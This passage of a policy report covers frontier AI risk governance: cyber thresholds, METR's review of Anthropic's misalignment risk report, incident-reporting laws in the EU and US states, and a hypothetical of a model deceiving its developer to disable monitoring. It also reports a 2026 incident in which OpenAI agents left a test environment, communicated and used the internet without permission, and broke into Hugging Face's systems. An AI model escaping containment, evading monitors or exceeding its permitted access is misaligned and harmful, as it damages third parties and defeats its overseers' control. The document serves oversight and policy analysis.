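Common thresholds are also scientifically difficult to set. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) separates problems on which experts lack a technical consensus from those where they agree on what to do but companies fail to do it. The right level for a cyber threshold belongs in the first group, because nobody can yet say with confidence how much real-world damage a given test score corresponds to. If governments fixed a number now, they might choose the wrong one and find it hard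 to change.

Tests can also go out of date quickly. UK AISI spent five months building its hardest test network and expected it to last much longer than it did. A law that required safeguards for any model able to beat the institute's previous network would already cover models well behind the best.

Companies that set their own thresholds have a conflict of interest that more experience will not remove. A lower threshold means more expense and delay for the company, while much of the harm from a threshold set too high would fall on others, such as a hospital whose network an attacker shuts down. Competition makes this worse, as the exceptions in OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies show. The best argument for a common rule is that both companies have in effect said they would find it easier to be careful if their competitors had to be careful too.

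Governments can agree that some models are dangerous without knowing the exact level at which a model becomes dangerous. This also weakens the scientific objection to a common minimum. OpenAI and UK AISI, using different evidence, both concluded that the Astra models had very serious cyber capabilities. A common minimum could begin with such clear cases by requiring that any model able to break into well-defended networks unaided have safeguards that an outside body has tested, both during development and before release. An expert body could update the tests every few months without a new law, and companies could still set stricter thresholds.

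This would require OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to respond in the same way to the same result, which their own frameworks do not. It would not settle the harder cases just below the threshold, and it would bind only companies against which a government is able and willing to enforce it.

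## An outside review of a company's risk report

When a developer says its models are safe enough, somebody outside the company has to check the claim. In October 2026 METR, the non-profit evaluator, published a review of Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning by pursuing aims their developer did not intend. METR agreed that the risk was low but thought Anthropic had not done enough to show this.

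### METR's task and its access

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) came out in August, ran to 186 pages and covered February to July. METR's task was to give an outside opinion on the section about misalignment. Anthropic's argument there has eight claims, and these carry most of the weight:

- The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide from testers.
- The misalignment that the company already knows about would do little harm.
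- Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that the company has missed, is very unlikely.
- Misalignment that appears only in certain situations may exist, but the expected harm is low.
- Monitoring, isolated test environments and other safeguards would probably limit the harm from known misalignment and from the kind that appears only in certain situations.

Anthropic rated the overall risk "low". The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that this was higher than the company's previous rating of "very low".

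Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their review "relatively lightweight". METR's reviewers had more to work from a year earlier for the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025): internal documents, written answers to their questions and interviews with staff.

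Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the October review. It did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the company's check of the text. The veto still matters because the public sees only the reviews that the company allows. Nothing indicates that Anthropic has ever blocked one, but someone reading a published review could not tell whether it had blocked others.

Anthropic's published risk report leaves out some examples that METR saw in the internal version. The company may have had a good reason to withhold them, since describing what a monitor missed could help someone evade it. But the examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

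### Why METR accepted the verdict and doubted the grounds

METR's best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

This difference matters because METR's reason for accepting the verdict becomes weaker with each more capable model. Similarly, two engineers might agree that a dam will hold this winter, one because she trusts the concrete and the other because the reservoir is half empty, but they would stop agreeing once rain filled the reservoir. New models arrive quickly, and METR had already published its evaluation of a newer one, Claude Opus 5.5, by the time the review came out.

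Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. A calculation with invented numbers shows why this doubt is serious. Suppose that, before any testing, there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and that the tests always clear a safe model.

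- If the tests miss 10% of dangerous models, a clean result lowers the chance of danger from 10% to about 1%.
- If they miss 70%, a clean result lowers it only to about 7%.

In the second case the company can truthfully report that it looked hard and found nothing, and the reader has learned very little.

Anthropic acknowledges some of this. Its own list of limitations includes the possibilities that models have stronger hidden abilities than it believes, and that they recognise tests more often than it believes. (It also asked Claude, its own model, to review the risk assessment, which is hardly a substitute for an outsider.)

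METR had raised similar objections before. In March, METR (2026) reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment assessment was. In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about a different risk, AI that automates research.

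### What an audit needs

In a third-party audit, an outside body examines a developer's claims against stated criteria. By that definition, METR's work was a review, not an audit, because nobody had set criteria for how much evidence of alignment is enough. Standards exist for most of what an audit needs, but they were written for other purposes.

| An audit needs | Nearest existing standard or rule | What it covers | What it leaves open for a frontier model |
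|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | ISO/IEC 42001 | How a company organises its work on AI | How much risk is acceptable |
| Access | EU AI Act | The European Commission's power to demand information and access to models | What a private auditor may see |
| Independence | ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Impartiality of bodies that certify management systems | Ties between evaluators and developers |
| Competence | ISO/IEC 42006 | What auditors of AI management systems must know | Skill in testing models and judging safety arguments |
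| A stated level of confidence | ISAE 3000 | "Limited" and "reasonable" assurance in reports by accountants and similar professionals | What evidence would justify either level |
| A duty to act on findings | ISO/IEC 42001 | Correcting failures to meet the standard | Whether a bad finding stops a release |

The lack of criteria is the hardest problem. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Companies do not make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to do well on it.

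*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for audits of the leading developers, would have auditors define their own measures instead of validating the ones a company has picked. This would make it harder for a company to select flattering tests. But if METR used one set of measures at Anthropic and another auditor used a different set at Google, a regulator could not compare the two verdicts. Auditors would need to share a core set of criteria and be free to add their own.

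METR's access has improved since it wrote its review. Five days before the review appeared, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

The first results show that giving an auditor more access does not necessarily give the public more evidence. On 5 November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR therefore had to ask readers to take much of the assessment on trust, although it had seen far more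 than the little it was shown for the review it published in full in October.

The terms improved in one respect. METR could say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. A further step would be to show the full text to someone with no commercial interest in it. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests giving the unredacted report to boards and executives, and in some cases to regulators.

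An auditor with deep access also becomes a target for thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. A company that shares its records with an auditor can reasonably ask how the auditor will protect them.

Whether METR is independent depends on which ties count. Anthropic holds that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, applies the stricter test used for accountants. Some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and METR works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties would probably have to step aside. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can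 take away any authority it has.

The October review is some evidence against the worry about independence, since a reviewer anxious to please is unlikely to have called the client's report far from adequate. METR also deserves credit for disclosing the social ties, which is how Gyges knew about them. *Audit Cards* (2025), an analysis of published evaluation reports, found that most left out the auditors' backgrounds and conflicts of interest. But Gyges's point about authority stands, because Anthropic chose the reviewer, set the terms and can end the arrangement.

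*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms of engagement so that companies cannot shop around for a friendly auditor, and a waiting period before people move between auditing and industry. The waiting period would make qualified auditors harder to find, because few people understand frontier models well enough to audit them, and many of those who do have worked at the companies or know people there.

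METR's work shows why that expertise is useful. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. No one could have found them just by reading a risk report. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, so the pool of outside reviewers may grow. NAAIMES's (2026) guidance for third-party evaluators could become the basis of a competence standard for people who run tests, but only for automated tests.

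Auditors should also say how sure they are. Under ISAE 3000, an accountant who gives limited assurance says that nothing they saw suggests the claim is wrong, while reasonable assurance is a positive opinion based on much more work. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance for AI, from a short audit of a particular system to continuous checking that should hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. METR described its confidence in ordinary words, which were clear enough, but a newspaper could still shorten them to "METR agrees that risk is low".

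**A duty to act** is the requirement that the current arrangements meet least. Anthropic has responded to criticism by revising documents, though nothing required it to. It sent METR a revised sabotage report in March, and in May METR (2026) again expected changes to the public version of the report it had reviewed.

The November findings are a harder test. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If METR is right, Anthropic should have responded sooner under its own policy. Nobody is responsible for deciding which of them is right. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, can ask for an outside review of the risk report, but Mowshowitz noted in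 *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so.

The White House Accord will not settle this either, because a company could apparently meet the Accord's year-end deadline for partnering with outside evaluators by commissioning a review as light as METR's in October.

### What a management-system certificate covers

Companies can already have an outside auditor certify their AI management system against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard that the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published in December 2023. An AI management system is the set of policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, records and reviews through which an organisation controls its work on AI. The standard requires the company to assess risks and effects on people, choose suitable controls, check whether they work and correct what goes wrong.

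ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets AI-specific requirements for certifiers, such as the competence of the audit team. It adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. When a certifier audits a company, a national accreditation body can check the certifier's own compliance with both standards, a layer of supervision that METR's work lacks.

But the certificate covers something different from METR's review. Suppose a company's procedure requires staff to test every new model for its ability to sabotage research, and requires the head of safety to sign off the result. The auditor can confirm that the procedure exists, that staff followed it for a sample of models, and that somebody dealt with any failures. The company can still pass if the test is too easy and misses most dangerous models. The standard sets no minimum score for a model and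 no level of risk that would prevent its release.

The timing also differs. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a check at least once a year, but a frontier developer may release several models between checks.

Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained accredited certification under ISO/IEC 42001. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological misuse, which the company had not noticed earlier. A good management system should make such a gap less likely and easier to trace, but it does not rule one out. A customer who saw only the certificate would not have known about the gap.

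A certificate is still useful to a later auditor, who will find named people to question and records to read. But a regulator would be wrong to accept one as evidence that a particular model is safe.

### European harmonised standards

The EU needs a different kind of standard, called a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission lists the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. An authority can still challenge the company, but has to show what is wrong.

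In May 2023 the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards to support the AI Act, on subjects including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. They missed the original deadline of April 2025. The draft on quality management, prEN 18286, reached public comment in October 2025. That month CEN and CENELEC adopted special measures to speed up the work, aiming to have the main standards available by the end of 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the Act's rules for high-risk systems, partly because companies did not yet have standards to follow.

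Europe could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001 for this purpose. The standard mainly helps an organisation manage AI in line with its own objectives, whereas the AI Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights from harm by the product. A company could manage the risks to its own business well and still sell a recruitment system that treats applicants unfairly.

The requested standards are for high-risk systems, such as software that selects job applicants or assesses borrowers, and would not have given METR a method for judging a frontier model. For the most capable general-purpose models, the Code of Practice serves in place of standards until suitable ones exist. It requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test such a model, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or the company has searched for an evaluator and failed to find one. The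 second exception could be important because there are few qualified evaluators.

### Where evaluators have found agreement

Standards bodies can only write down good practice once specialists agree on what it is. One way to find out whether they do is a Delphi study. Organisers put proposals to a panel of experts, show them how the whole panel responded, and ask again. Panellists usually answer anonymously, so that well-known experts have less influence than they would in a meeting.

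The Evals-Consensus initiative used this method for AI evaluation in 2026. It publicly fixed its procedure in advance and sought people from governance, policy, academia, industry and evaluation practice (*2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest*, 2026). After a public consultation, it released its first guidance in June, along with a statement signed by individuals and organisations from around the world. The guidance recommends that evaluators adopt shared practices for constructing, documenting, maintaining, using and reporting their tests (*2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest*, 2026).

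Reuel and colleagues describe a systematic review of which practices specialists consider useful, which serves as groundwork for a Delphi exercise on evaluation standards. Two reviewers took part at each step to limit individual bias. Reuel and colleagues admit that such a review can favour highly cited work over new or marginal views, which matters in a field where last year's methods may no longer be adequate.

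Agreement on how to document a test would have helped METR, because it could have compared Anthropic's methods with a common list. But it would not have settled how much evidence of alignment is enough. The people who would use a standard have different interests on that question. A developer has reason to prefer criteria it can meet without revealing confidential work. An auditor wants the freedom to follow up whatever looks suspicious. A regulator needs results it can compare across companies, which limits how far each auditor can depart from a set procedure.

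### Who can demand the evidence

All of METR's access depended on Anthropic's consent. The UK AI Security Institute relies on consent too, and *Guardrails for growth*, written by MPs, criticised the UK's lack of statutory powers of access and verification.

An official who read METR's review could have used a power of access to require Anthropic to hand over the monitoring examples it left out of the public report. With a power of verification, the official could also have compared the company's account with its logs, or run the monitor on new cases to see what it missed.

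The European Commission already has both kinds of power over general-purpose models. It could use them to find out whether Anthropic's tests would detect a dangerous model, which METR could not settle. It would need staff who can attack a monitoring system, as METR's staff did, and it would still have to decide how many misses are too many.

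## Incident-reporting laws in the EU and three US states

METR saw Anthropic's records because Anthropic agreed to show them. An incident-reporting law, by contrast, requires a company to tell a government office, by a deadline, about any event of a kind listed in the law.

Four laws require developers of frontier models to report incidents. The EU's AI Act has required reports from providers of the most capable models since August 2025. No US federal law clearly requires them, as Fischer and Presta point out in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026), so American developers report mainly under state laws. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) take effect on 1 January 2027.

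### The four laws side by side

The Code in the table is the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. "Operations" are the calculations a computer performs while training a model, and their number is a rough measure of the model's size.

| | EU AI Act, Article 55 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who must report** | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (presumed above 10²⁵ operations) | Developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | As in California |
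| **Reportable event** | Serious incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident |
| **What starts the clock** | Act: not specified. Code: awareness that the model was involved | Discovery of the incident | A determination that an incident has occurred, or facts that support a reasonable belief that it has | Facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred |
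| **Deadline** | Act: "without undue delay". Code: 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| **Imminent risk of death or serious injury** | No separate deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| **Recipient** | The AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
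| **Confidentiality** | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information | Exempt from public-records requests | Exempt from public-records requests | Exempt from public-records requests |
| **Maximum fine** | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

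The 24-hour disclosure goes to whichever authority suits the emergency, such as the police.

A large developer faces a much bigger fine in the EU than in California. The guide to the AI Act by FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, gives the EU fine as 3% of turnover, which is €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion. A developer of that size would hardly notice California's $1 million fine, so the embarrassment of a lawsuit by the Attorney General is probably a stronger deterrent there.

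The state fines for failing to report also apply only to developers whose annual revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. A start-up with less revenue that trains a very large model must still report incidents, but none of the three laws sets a fine if it doesn't.

The EU's threshold for the computing used to train a model is a tenth of the threshold in the three state laws. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would normally come under the EU's reporting duty and fall outside all three state laws.

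### What counts as a serious incident in the EU

The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

- **Death, or serious harm to a person's health.** "Indirectly" makes this fairly wide. A doctor who relies on a wrong answer and gives a patient the wrong drug stands between the model and the harm, but the harm can still count.
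- **Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.** The disruption has to be both. If an AI agent shuts down a power station for six hours and engineers restore everything, the provider could argue that the disruption was serious but reversible.
- **Infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights.** Discrimination by a recruitment tool is the obvious example. The word "serious" does not appear in this part, so on its face even a small infringement counts.
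- **Serious harm to property or the environment.** The Act does not say whether copied data or stolen software is "property". This matters for AI incidents, because an intruder can copy a company's most valuable files and leave the originals intact.

All four require actual harm, so the definition doesn't cover near misses, such as a model breaking into a hospital's network and leaving without altering anything.

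The definition is also hard to apply to the companies that Article 55 regulates, because it refers to a malfunction of an AI *system* and they provide models. A model under test inside a company usually has tools and a working environment, so it probably counts as part of a system, but a provider might contest this.

Several EU documents clarify the definition, but none of them can change it.

The Code's five-day rule for serious cybersecurity breaches fills much of the gap left by the Act, but only for companies that have signed.

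The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models also treat cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. Fischer and Presta stress that the guidelines are not binding. The guidelines do show how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, and a company that ignores them risks an expensive dispute. But the EU's courts have final authority to interpret the Act, and they could decide that it doesn't cover a breach that causes no harm.

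The Commission's reporting template sets out how to report but doesn't settle when to report. As act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains, the template makes clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason to hesitate.

According to the Future of Life Institute, the Code can also oblige a signatory to review its safety framework early after a near miss, even when the company has nothing to report. The AI Office will learn of the near miss only if the company explains why it changed the framework, or if officials ask.

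### What counts as a critical safety incident in the three states

California, New York and Illinois use the same four-part definition, almost word for word. A critical safety incident is any of these:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm;
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury; or
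- a frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The three states define catastrophic risk in virtually identical terms, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). It means a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

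Deception is the only item on the list that can be reportable before it has caused any harm. It does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it, which is sensible because developers would otherwise have a reason to avoid such tests. But the developer has to judge whether the deception showed a "materially increased" risk of catastrophe, and an official would find it hard to prove that judgment wrong because most of the evidence is on the company's own computers.

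Under this definition, if a foreign spy agency copied the weights of the world's most capable model and nobody was hurt, none of the three states would require the developer to report the theft. In Europe, a signatory of the Code would have to report it within five days.

SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" in two ways. The definition in its whistleblower protections includes theft of model weights that results in property damage. The legislature left this wider wording out of the definition for incident reports.

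The state laws are in one respect stricter than the AI Act on injuries, because they cover any bodily injury caused by a loss of control, a term none of the three states defines. A broken finger caused this way would count in California but might not be "serious harm" in the EU. The Act covers more causes, however. If a chatbot under normal control gives dangerous medical advice and a user ends up in hospital, the provider may have to report it under the Act, while the state laws would not normally apply.

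### The separate duty for high-risk systems

Article 73 of the AI Act creates another reporting duty, for providers of high-risk systems such as software that selects job applicants. They report to national market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale in each country, rather than to the AI Office. The definition of a serious incident is the same. Providers have up to 15 days to report in general, 10 after a death, and two for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

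It is hard to say when this duty starts. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, they now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) gives 2 August 2028 as the date for systems built into regulated products.

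Article 73 is not among the postponed articles. The amended timetable, which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces, sets 2 August 2026 as the general starting date. The exceptions include the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, but not the chapter containing Article 73. Formally, the reporting duty therefore already applies to providers of high-risk systems, but the rules for classifying a system as high-risk do not yet apply. The most natural reading is that the duty has no practical effect until December 2027 for stand-alone systems. A provider that wants to be safe could start reporting now.

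The Commission published draft guidance on Article 73, with a reporting form, in September 2025. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* notes that the guidance does not cover general-purpose models, so frontier developers can use it only as an indication of how the Commission reads the shared definition. The guidance also addresses overlaps between laws. For example, banks already report computer failures under financial rules, so they would report an AI incident under Article 73 only if it affected fundamental rights, as discriminatory lending does.

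### Deadlines for an event discovered on 1 February 2027

Suppose a large developer discovers an event at 09:00 on Monday 1 February 2027 and immediately has enough evidence for a reasonable belief that its model was involved. It has signed the EU Code, and all three state laws cover the model. The model came out after 2 August 2025, so the developer must already comply with the EU rules, whereas providers of older models have until August 2027.

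Here are three different events that it might have discovered:

- **Harmless intrusion.** During a test, the model breaks into another company's server. It takes nothing, damages nothing and does not deceive its developer.
- **Serious injury.** An agent running a factory machine ignores commands to stop, and a worker loses two fingers. Engineers then disconnect it, so the danger is over.
- **Imminent threat to life.** The model has deceived its developer in order to switch off monitoring, and has broken into the control system of a chemical plant. Nobody is hurt yet, but a toxic leak could happen at any moment.

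| Event | EU, under the Code | California | New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless intrusion | Saturday 6 February, 09:00, if the breach is "serious"; otherwise no report | No report | No report |
| Serious injury | Tuesday 16 February, 09:00 | Tuesday 16 February | Thursday 4 February, 09:00 |
| Imminent threat to life | Saturday 6 February, 09:00 | Emergency disclosure by Tuesday 2 February, 09:00; report by Tuesday 16 February | Emergency disclosure by Tuesday 2 February, 09:00; report by Thursday 4 February, 09:00 |

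The European times come from adding 120 hours for a cybersecurity breach and 360 hours for a serious injury. The Code's limits are maximums, and the Act's requirement to report without undue delay still applies. California sets its deadline in days, so its report is due by the end of the fifteenth day after discovery.

The hours run continuously, but local times differ. If the developer is in San Francisco, 09:00 there is noon in New York and 18:00 in Brussels, so its report on the intrusion would be due at 18:00 Brussels time on a Saturday.

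Small changes in the facts change the deadlines substantially. If the factory worker had died, the European deadline would be 09:00 on Thursday 11 February, but the state deadlines would stay the same. If the attack on the chemical plant had already caused a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the developer would have to report to the AI Office by 09:00 on Wednesday 3 February.

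The chemical plant example also shows a weakness in the European rules. The Code sets deadlines by the type of harm or breach and has none for a danger that is still developing. A company that waited until Saturday to report an imminent toxic leak would surely have delayed unduly, but would have met the Code's deadline for a breach.

The state laws are better here, though their 24-hour rule covers only events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. In California and New York, it is unclear whether the emergency disclosure replaces the ordinary report or is required in addition to it, so a careful company would send both.

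The timetable changes again if the developer is slow to understand what has happened. Suppose its staff notice strange records on Monday but don't confirm the factory incident until Thursday morning. In California, the company could say that it discovered the incident on Thursday, which would give it until Friday 19 February to report. In Illinois, if Monday's records already supported a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, the report would be due on Thursday morning, just as the staff finished checking. New York's law includes both tests, discovery "or" reasonable belief, and a company that was late under one would naturally argue that the other applied.

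### South Korea, Japan and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act treats incidents as part of risk management. Developers of systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations must identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life, maintain a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The Act sets no fixed deadline for reporting a particular incident. The ministry can investigate suspected violations and order a company to correct them. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised at least a year's grace before imposing any.

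Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 contains no duty to report AI incidents and no penalties. The government can look into cases where AI has harmed people's rights, and give companies guidance or advice. Other laws may still require a company to report an AI incident. For example, if an AI agent leaked sensitive personal data, Japan's privacy law would require a preliminary report within about three to five days and a full report within 30 days, or 60 if someone probably acted with malicious intent.

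China has the shortest deadlines, but they apply to cybersecurity incidents in general. Since November 2025, most network operators have had to report a sufficiently serious incident to the provincial internet regulator within four hours of discovering it, and operators of critical infrastructure have had one hour. Whether an incident is serious enough depends on factors such as how many people's data leaked, so a model's escape from its developer's control might not qualify if it did little damage. Separate rules from 2023 require providers of generative AI services to report illegal content and illegal use.

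### The proposed FRONTIER Act

When Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, he complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation, the Springfield Business Journal reported. On 23 July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced a similar federal bill, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act, with four co-sponsors from both parties. It would require developers of models above 10²⁶ operations to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours to a new under secretary in the Commerce Department.

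The bill keeps the states' term but changes its meaning. Unauthorised access to model weights, loss of control of a model, and deception used to subvert the developer's controls would all count, even if nobody was hurt. The developer in the example would probably have to report the harmless intrusion by 09:00 on Thursday 4 February, if breaking out of a test counts as loss of control. The bill doesn't define loss of control, so the company could dispute this.

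The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model, including its use inside the company, after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last 45 days and a final one 90. Fines for disobeying could reach $10 million, and each day would count as a separate violation.

The bill would do much less to help officials find out what had happened. Until the department wrote fuller rules, a report would need to contain only the date, the reason the event qualified and whether it involved internal use. The bill gives officials no power to demand documents, so the under secretary could receive a three-sentence report of a very dangerous event and have no legal means of getting more detail.

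If Congress passed the bill, it would override the incident-reporting duties in SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Developers would then have a single US reporting deadline and definition of an incident, but states could no longer experiment with stricter reporting rules.

### What a common form could change

Companies and officials could remove some of the differences between these laws without new legislation. The contents of the report would be the easiest to align. The states ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a short, plain description, and their reporting systems also record whether the event involved internal use of a model. The EU Code's list is much longer, so a form based on it, with the states' few questions added, would work in all four jurisdictions.

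New York is the best place to start using a shared incident-reporting form, because its new office can write its own rules and may consider requiring further information after an incident. California's and Illinois's agencies could adopt the same form, though it is less clear that they could compel a company to provide the further information.

California's agency must publish anonymous incident totals every year from January 2027, New York's from 2028 and Illinois's from 2029. An event reported in all three states would appear in all three totals, so adding them up would count it three times. If the agencies put a shared incident number on every report of the same event, they could publish a combined total that counts the event once, without naming the company.

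Companies can also deal with the different deadlines themselves by sending every report by the earliest deadline. None of the four laws prevents this, and the three states let a company amend its report later. But an early report contains more guesses, which a company's lawyers may not want in writing.

Only legislators can change the definitions so that a developer must tell California about stolen weights even if nobody was hurt. Legislators would also have to act to raise the fines, extend them to smaller developers or turn the Code's five-day rule for cyber breaches into law, because a reporting form cannot make any of these changes.

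A state would also have to change its law before it could accept a European report in place of its own. All three states can let developers follow a federal rule instead of the state's if it is about as strict, but they cannot do the same for EU law, however closely it matches. Federal guidance can qualify as well as legislation, so even the voluntary US guidance on control incidents might qualify if it were strict enough. Illinois also requires the federal rule to mandate independent audits, so one federal text might satisfy California and New York but not Illinois.

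The states' rules on sharing reports with other governments are a less obvious obstacle. California and Illinois allow reports to go to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but neither state lists foreign regulators. New York allows its office to send reports to "other governmental entities", which may include the AI Office. If the developer in the example told only California about the factory injury, officials there would have no clear authority to warn EU regulators, even if a factory in Belgium was using the same agent.

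## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident under several reporting regimes

In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking skills, OpenAI's models left their test environment and compromised some of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to OpenAI, the models obtained a limited amount of private data, and nobody has reported an injury. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the incident. California did not require a report, and no US federal law clearly did.

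### Timeline

Most of the dates before September come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The dates of the outside investigation come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
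| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an internal service fails. During the repairs, staff clear the agents' messages without understanding their significance |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion and says it has told law enforcement |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI leads staff to the agents' activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects that activity to Hugging Face |
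| 21 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face and the public |
| 29 July to 16 August | Investigators from METR and Redwood Research make three visits to OpenAI |
| 2 August | The European Commission's enforcement powers begin |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the investigators publish separate reports |
| 18 September | News breaks that the Commission has had no formal report of another OpenAI incident, at RubyGems |
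| 9 October | Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, describes the AI Office's first requests for information |
| November | The Commission's further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic become public |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that the Commission is preparing formal investigations |

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, it knew that an AI agent system was responsible but not which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It learned whose agents they were five days later, and only because OpenAI noticed a problem on its own network.

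The delay also affects the reporting deadline, because the EU Code's reporting period apparently started on 20 July, when OpenAI learned that its models were involved, nine days after the break-in. A company that monitors its models badly therefore gets a later deadline. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but that system was not running on these tests.

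### Did the EU duty apply?

OpenAI seems to have told the AI Office about the incident promptly. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, an unsigned article, quotes a Commission official as saying on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission of their incidents before these became public. (In Anthropic's separate incident, a Claude model had gained access to three outside organisations during tests.) If the official was right, OpenAI reported the incident within about a day of making the connection, well inside the Code's five-day limit for a serious cybersecurity breach.

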